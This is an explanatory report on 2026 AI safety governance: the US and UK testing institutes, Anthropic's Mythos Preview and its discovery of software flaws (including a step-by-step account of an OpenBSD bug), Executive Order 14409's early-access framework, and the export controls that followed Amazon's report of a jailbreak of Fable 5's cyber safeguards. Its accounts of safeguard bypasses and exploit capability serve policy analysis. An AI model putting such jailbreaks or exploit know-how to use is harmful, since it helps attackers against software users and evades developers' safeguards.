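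The difference in expertise is probably smaller than the difference in money. Transformer describes the US center's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But the center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took charge of the center while keeping his NIST post.

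UK AISI appears to have more influence within its own government. It contributes to regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In October 2026 it was still publishing technical guidance on how to test frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

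### Britain loses early access for a month

UK AISI's money and connections don't guarantee it access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ticong notes that UK AISI could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

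The refusal came only weeks after UK AISI reported the fake identities and malicious code. The report may have prompted it, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests, and it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations. The second explanation is not entirely convincing, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted in the same way. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic.

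Later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which summarizes a Politico report. If that was already the policy, it might also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

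Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more practical reason, that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at breaking into computers, but withholding the models would have meant losing the better-funded institute's tests when they are most useful. The administration had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

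### The order to stop publishing

The US center used to report publicly on the capabilities of the models it tested. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause these reports while they implemented Executive Order 14409, on early government access to frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources, says the center would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies.

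A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which doesn't explain why the reports had to stop. The order came as officials were increasingly worried that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the government could have withheld the details that could help an attacker and published the rest, as the team that tested DNA screening did.

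Some officials also objected, telling the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The halt was not total, since the center's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, after the order to stop. If the center publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models and withholds those of American ones, buyers will get a misleading comparison that favors American companies. One exception doesn't establish such a policy, however, and assessing foreign AI is part of the center's job.

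AP contrasts this with car safety. The US government crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards, so a buyer can compare two cars without trusting either manufacturer. The US center has published no comparable record for the newest American AI models, so a hospital or bank choosing between two of them has to rely on UK AISI, private testers or the developers themselves.

### Reporting to the White House

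On November 8, 2026, AP reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report from The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

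The government's stated reason was poor coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. Some people outside the government also see an advantage, because a center closer to the president might gain prominence and money. If the center's tests had little influence on the export controls in June, its staff may well do more good working closer to the officials who make such decisions.

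Critics fear that the White House will politicize judgments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

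The critics have not shown that anyone altered a finding, and most of the evidence about the new arrangement comes from anonymous sources. But the arrangement gives Cairncross a lot of power. He helped order the halt in publication, his office asked companies to keep models from UK AISI, and under the reported plan he would supervise three of the center's senior officials. If he overruled the testers on a dangerous model, the public might never find out.

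Closeness to political leaders is not necessarily the problem. Leung advises the prime minister while helping to run UK AISI, and Transformer counts this as a strength. The important difference is that UK AISI still publishes findings, so outsiders might notice if the government's decisions don't match them.

### Dependence on companies and political control

A testing agency could become less useful to the public because it depends on companies or because politicians control it. Companies decide whether to provide a model, which version to provide and which findings to describe in a system card. Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 is an example, whatever the reason for it. Elected leaders or their appointees decide who runs the agency, what it may study and whether anyone hears the results, as with the order to stop publishing.

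Only the first is close to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires intent by the industry. None of the reporting shows that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger center just before the halt, and AP reports that it also wanted policymakers to give the center more money. OpenAI may want a government tester whose approval reassures customers, but then it would have a reason to want public reports.

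Political control can also hurt companies, so more of it could leave the center with less access to their models. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A company in such a dispute might hesitate to give the government an unprotected model and a list of the model's weaknesses.

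The remedies differ too. Congress has considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center into law and raise its yearly funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish it. But Transformer says the bill would mostly let the center continue its current work, so developers could presumably still refuse to provide a model.

A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, though it would not require them to follow the auditors' advice. To reduce dependence on companies, a law would need to give the center a right to test frontier models before release. To limit political control, it would need to set a deadline for the center to publish at least a summary of each test, with the dangerous details removed.

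## Claude Mythos Preview and the US system of early access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. The company's tests had shown that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to attack them. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access so they could repair their software, and briefed the US government. Two months later, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal system for this kind of early access.

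### Anthropic's own tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for both. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found a flaw, it wrote a report with an exploit as proof. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and had a final copy filter out bugs that were real but unimportant.

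The oldest flaw they found was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in the code that tracks which pieces of data have arrived over a network. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data, and each new message contains a range that can close a gap or add one. If one message closed the only gap and added another, the system would try to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and crash. A message could do both only if its range started below the gap and also above everything received so far. That is normally impossible, but the numbers that mark positions in the data wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion, and OpenBSD didn't check where the range started. If an attacker chose a start about 2.1 billion away from the real data, both comparisons came out true.

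Anyone who could connect to such a machine could therefore crash it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen more findings.

The model's ability to write exploits was a bigger change. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked the model for a way to run their own code on somebody else's machine, and had a complete exploit by the next morning.

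Only part of this was unforeseen. Officials already knew that AI could help hackers, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, said in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that when a model like this appears, others are usually close behind. But the individual flaws were new to the software's maintainers, and the speed of the improvement surprised even Anthropic's researchers. A month earlier, they had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

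Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept the details confidential. It instead published hashes of some of its reports, which are digital fingerprints that will let anyone confirm that a report published later is the one Anthropic held in April. This guards against invented findings, but it can't show whether Anthropic exaggerated how severe a flaw was. Anthropic relied on contractors to check severity. They reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them.

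### One ability, two uses

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made it better at repairing software. Defenders can use an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, while attackers can find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a repair. Mythos Preview could turn flaws found this way into exploits before many users had installed the fix.

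Who gets the model first therefore matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as they did from earlier bug-finding tools, but think attackers could gain more at first if developers release models carelessly. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack worried them most. Anthropic also had no safeguards that it trusted to block such uses while allowing legitimate ones.

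The White House gave a slightly different account of the decision. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with officials but presents the decision as its own. Both accounts may be partly right, but if a company and an agency each take credit for a decision, it is hard to hold either responsible for it later.

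### Who got access, and who chose them

Anthropic named its program Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain.

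Anthropic appears to have picked the first partners itself. At the end of April, however, the White House opposed its plan to add roughly 70 companies, for a total of about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend US networks, was already using Mythos. The government therefore had its own interest in how Anthropic divided its computing capacity among users.

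As far as is known, no law gave the White House a veto, yet Anthropic didn't announce an expansion until June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company worked closely with the government and others for several weeks, then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. That was twice the number the White House had objected to adding. The new partners included companies in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

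A place in the program also has commercial value. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they could use the model while smaller competitors could not. Anthropic planned to charge partners once the free credits ran out, and within weeks it released Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan customers' code. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also gave it a political reason to show that the government needed its technology. These interests don't make the warning false, but they make outside tests more important.

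### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies with their own engineers could often fix these flaws quickly. For example, Mozilla repaired 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

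Open-source projects fixed flaws much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write the fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. They were already dealing with a large number of poor bug reports written by AI.

The gap was still wide in the autumn. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists these figures for open-source software as of November 2. They include flaws of every severity and flaws that other Claude models found.

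| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The security firms had also confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on after their review. Others had already reported some of those, but Anthropic says limited capacity kept it from reporting many real ones. Until someone fixes them, an attacker with a similar model could find them too.

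The count of repairs may also give Anthropic too much credit. The security company VulnCheck examined the public list and found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. In one case, the startup AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. An earlier complaint from VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity is now out of date. CSO quoted him as saying that the project had produced "very little concrete data", and he could trace only one entry in the public vulnerability database to it. By November, Anthropic's dashboard counted 230 such entries.

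### Outside tests and the skeptics

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on the model and mostly confirmed that it was a step forward. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. On average, the model completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

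The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial plant, in the first round of tests. The version that Glasswing partners received completed it in three of ten attempts.

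Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the skeptics' case most carefully. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well models write exploits. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview.

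It was less clear how much better the model was than older ones at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities in public records across 21 large organizations rose to 262% above its 2025 average. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free computing for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

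The skeptics' best evidence comes from curl, a data-transfer library whose code people had already examined heavily, including with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and reported four that were not real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools. Curl is only one project, and unusually well checked, so this result can't establish what the model would find in neglected software. But it suggests that much of what Glasswing found came from searching hard where few people had looked.

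Epoch concluded that the model's advance in exploits was real, and that its advantage in finding flaws came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This changes the argument for secrecy less than one might expect. If older models can already find many of the flaws, so can attackers, which makes the slow repairs more urgent and means that withholding one model protects less.

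### The April 7 meeting

An Anthropic official told Nextgov that the company briefed senior officials on the model before any outside release. Those briefed included staff of the US testing center and of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and essential services. The briefings covered both attack and defense. Intelligence agencies are known to stockpile exploits for use against foreign networks, and Adamski saw "huge potential" in the technology for such work. She added that a flaw in an enemy's network may also exist in American ones, so the government would have to decide whether to use it or repair it.

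On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos Preview and similar models. Bloomberg reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. JPMorgan was the only bank among the named Glasswing partners, so the chiefs who attended may have had no access to Mythos Preview.

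The public learned of the meeting from the press two days later. Hassett then confirmed it on Fox News, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had no doubt that the meeting reflected Anthropic's talks with the government, but neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury has published what the officials told the banks or how they had checked it.

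*A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation), by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that this silence creates legal trouble for the banks. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware must act on serious warning signs, and public companies must disclose material cyber risks to investors. If hackers later broke into one of the banks, shareholders could argue that its directors had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials. The bank could reply that the warning was vague, and a court would have no official record to settle the matter.

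Shah proposes that the financial regulators and CISA issue joint guidance with four parts:

- The agencies would describe in advance the conditions that justify such a meeting, such as credible evidence that a model is far better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws.
- They would specify who must attend, including the largest banks and major energy and healthcare organizations.
- They would send those who attended a written summary within a fixed period.
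- Each organization would pass the summary to its board's risk committee and document its response.

Regulators have reasons to prefer an unrecorded conversation, since opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and a record may become an informal precedent that limits what officials can do next time. Shah answers that officials gave up much of that freedom when they delivered the warning. The banks' lawyers are now working out what the warning required of the banks, without help from the officials who gave it.

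That is a good answer as far as the banks are concerned. Officials who know they must write a summary may still wait longer before calling a meeting, which could be harmful if an attack is close, but this risk is smaller with a short summary than with a transcript. Shah's proposal does little for the public, though, since the summary would stay confidential under the rules that protect bank examinations. Outsiders would need to know at least who attended, who supplied the evidence and whether anybody had checked it to judge whether a company's warning had too much influence. The agencies could publish these details after a few months without exposing any flaws.

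### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. The access system has these main features:

- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting White House officials, CISA and others.
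- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets that standard.
- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", meaning organizations that may use a restricted model before the public.
- Developers and the government work together to choose those partners.

The standard covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The testing center at the Commerce Department, which had already tested frontier models for nearly two years, has no named role, though its parent body, NIST, is one of several that the lead agencies must consult.

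The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and operators of essential services. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws found, and help decide which to repair first. That is the right problem to work on, given how few open-source flaws maintainers have patched. But coordination alone will not give volunteer maintainers more time to make repairs, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

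The order does not address whether the government may keep a flaw secret for its own use. The NSA helps form the clearinghouse and also benefits from flaws in foreign networks. A company that reports a flaw might reasonably want a promise that somebody will fix it.

Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read as authorizing a mandatory license or approval before release. That limit applies only to this section, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's models. A developer may therefore doubt that it can safely refuse a voluntary request from the same government.

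### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21, and the White House had shown companies a draft two days earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the draft asked developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release and to give operators of essential services early access. Participation was already voluntary in this version.

Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop AI models, also lobbied against the order. Semafor reports that they found allies among officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported voluntary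 review.

The version Trump signed twelve days later shortened the earlier draft's 90-day period to 30 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both call it nearly identical to that draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the cut the AI industry's "latest victory".

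The cut from 90 days to 30 was real, but the draft reportedly counted back from a model's release, while the signed order counts back from its release to trusted partners. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on March 1 and to the public on June 1. If the draft meant public release, the government would have received the model by March 3. Under the signed order, it could receive it as early as January 30. The government loses the most early access when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once. The draft's 90 days were also a minimum, while the signed order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer can offer a week and still comply.

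This is good evidence that private technologists and investors influenced the order, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. It is weaker evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026), and Trump might have reached the same result without the calls. Nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better than 30. The process is still troubling, because a few people who could call the president were able to change the terms overnight, while a hospital that would suffer from an attack had no comparable chance to object.

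### The framework since August

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing the next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not publish the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

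Little is public about how officials have used the framework since. In September, the White House asked to test new models before UK AISI did. This suggests that the US government expects to see them first, but it is unclear whether that testing took place under the framework. If it did, the request shows how jointly choosing trusted partners can turn into excluding one of them.

Anthropic meanwhile continued to run its own system of access. In October it moved Glasswing members into its Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models. Anthropic decides on the applications, so defenders who want to use them may depend more on the company's rules than on the government's.

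### Secrecy and independent checks

The government has good reasons to classify some of this work. Attackers could learn from a published test which techniques the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. The benchmarks may also use flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to protect it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers.

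But secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu in October, objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch an error. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model reaches the public without review, and if it is too low, a harmless model is delayed for a month and the developer can't see enough of the reasoning to dispute it.

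Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are nonprofit or university-run organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. They already have secure facilities and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

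This would improve technical quality and protect against capture by developers. It would protect less against government pressure, because the assessors would depend for contracts on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that thought the NSA had misjudged a model might hesitate to say so, and its findings would probably be classified. Giving the assessors' reports to the relevant congressional committees would help, since somebody outside the executive branch could see when the assessors and the NSA disagreed.

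Liu's second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. The case for this proposal is stronger than for the first, because the criteria would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. Applicants could find out why they had failed, and outsiders could check whether the partners were the organizations with the most to protect or the ones with the best connections. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that might need powerful defensive tools. Without published criteria, a small water company cannot know whether it qualifies or whom to ask.

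## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the export controls of June 2026

A week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

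### From launch to shutdown and back

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give the fullest account of the episode, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Together with other reporting and Anthropic's statements, it supports this sequence:

- On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released both models. It had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
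- Within two days, Amazon researchers found the jailbreak and Amazon reported it to Anthropic.
- On June 11, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Both were offline by about 10 p.m.
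- On June 26, the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- On June 30, it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the rule covered its own foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to a technology counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in the United States. The NSA, which was using Mythos 5, was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

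### The government's case

Officials believed the jailbreak unlocked the restricted model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, the danger was serious, because Anthropic itself considered those abilities too dangerous to release.

They also faulted the company's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. David Sacks, who still advised the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to do one or the other and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details.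 The two sides also disagree about how quickly Anthropic's executives could be reached by phone.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who had access to Mythos. They had approved its list of 111 organizations, and the company later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

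The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered a step that some officials already wanted. Semafor's sources said the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the same jailbreak. That would have been a good reason to act quickly, but it is unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

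### The case against the controls

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked a specific behavior rather than a wide range of forbidden help. The company argued that no developer could release a frontier model if the government recalled models whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

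The risk of a jailbreak had been foreseen. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Fable 5's model card already described one. UK AISI had developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks by AI agents. Amazon could add evidence of how much a jailbreak helped an attacker, which was the point the two sides disputed.

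Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles, to review Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the model had only helped with ordinary defensive work. According to Fortune (2026), she found the jailbreak easy but thought that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic was not paying her. The administration called her a "radical Democrat", which is not a rebuttal of her technical argument.

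Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Critics of the controls feared that developers would try to avoid similar punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Stamos had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and thought other models could do the same things.

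These critics were well informed but not neutral. Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the report, and security professionals had just lost a tool that many of them wanted. Someone still had to run the technique on several models and compare the results.

### Tests after the shutdown

Anthropic published such a comparison on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to get code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's statement of June 12 had not mentioned the code. Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested on the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

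If these results are right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But the examples don't show the limits of the jailbreak, which might have produced more dangerous help with a harder target. To find out, a tester would have to try the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but it hasn't published results from such a test.

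Anthropic also called the unlocked behavior "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which describes the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's safeguards should block, and the list included exploit development. Defenders use exploit code too, so the work may well have been harmless, but officials had some reason to see a failure of the safeguards.

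Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how much more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so by Anthropic's own account the change did little to hinder attackers.

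Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in Lutnick's department thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of their view, and officials had told the center that month to pause its public reports.

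An outside test in July gives some support. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four frontier models under identical conditions. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but the testers broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. The test took place after the repair, so it can't show how strong Fable 5's safeguards were on June 12, but it suggests that controls aimed at one company missed weaker safeguards elsewhere. An administration official had told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

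### Amazon as investor, supplier and competitor

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was a Glasswing partner. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business while also developing AI itself. In testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) lists Amazon and Anthropic among the six leading developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit.

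Amazon had conflicting interests in a shutdown of Fable 5. A shutdown could lower the value of its stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it stopped sales of Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud. But it could also help Amazon's own models, and a warning might please a government that buys Amazon's services. Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain, which makes a deliberate attack on Anthropic unlikely. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models were a concern. It is unclear whether he expected export controls, though he almost certainly knew of the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration.

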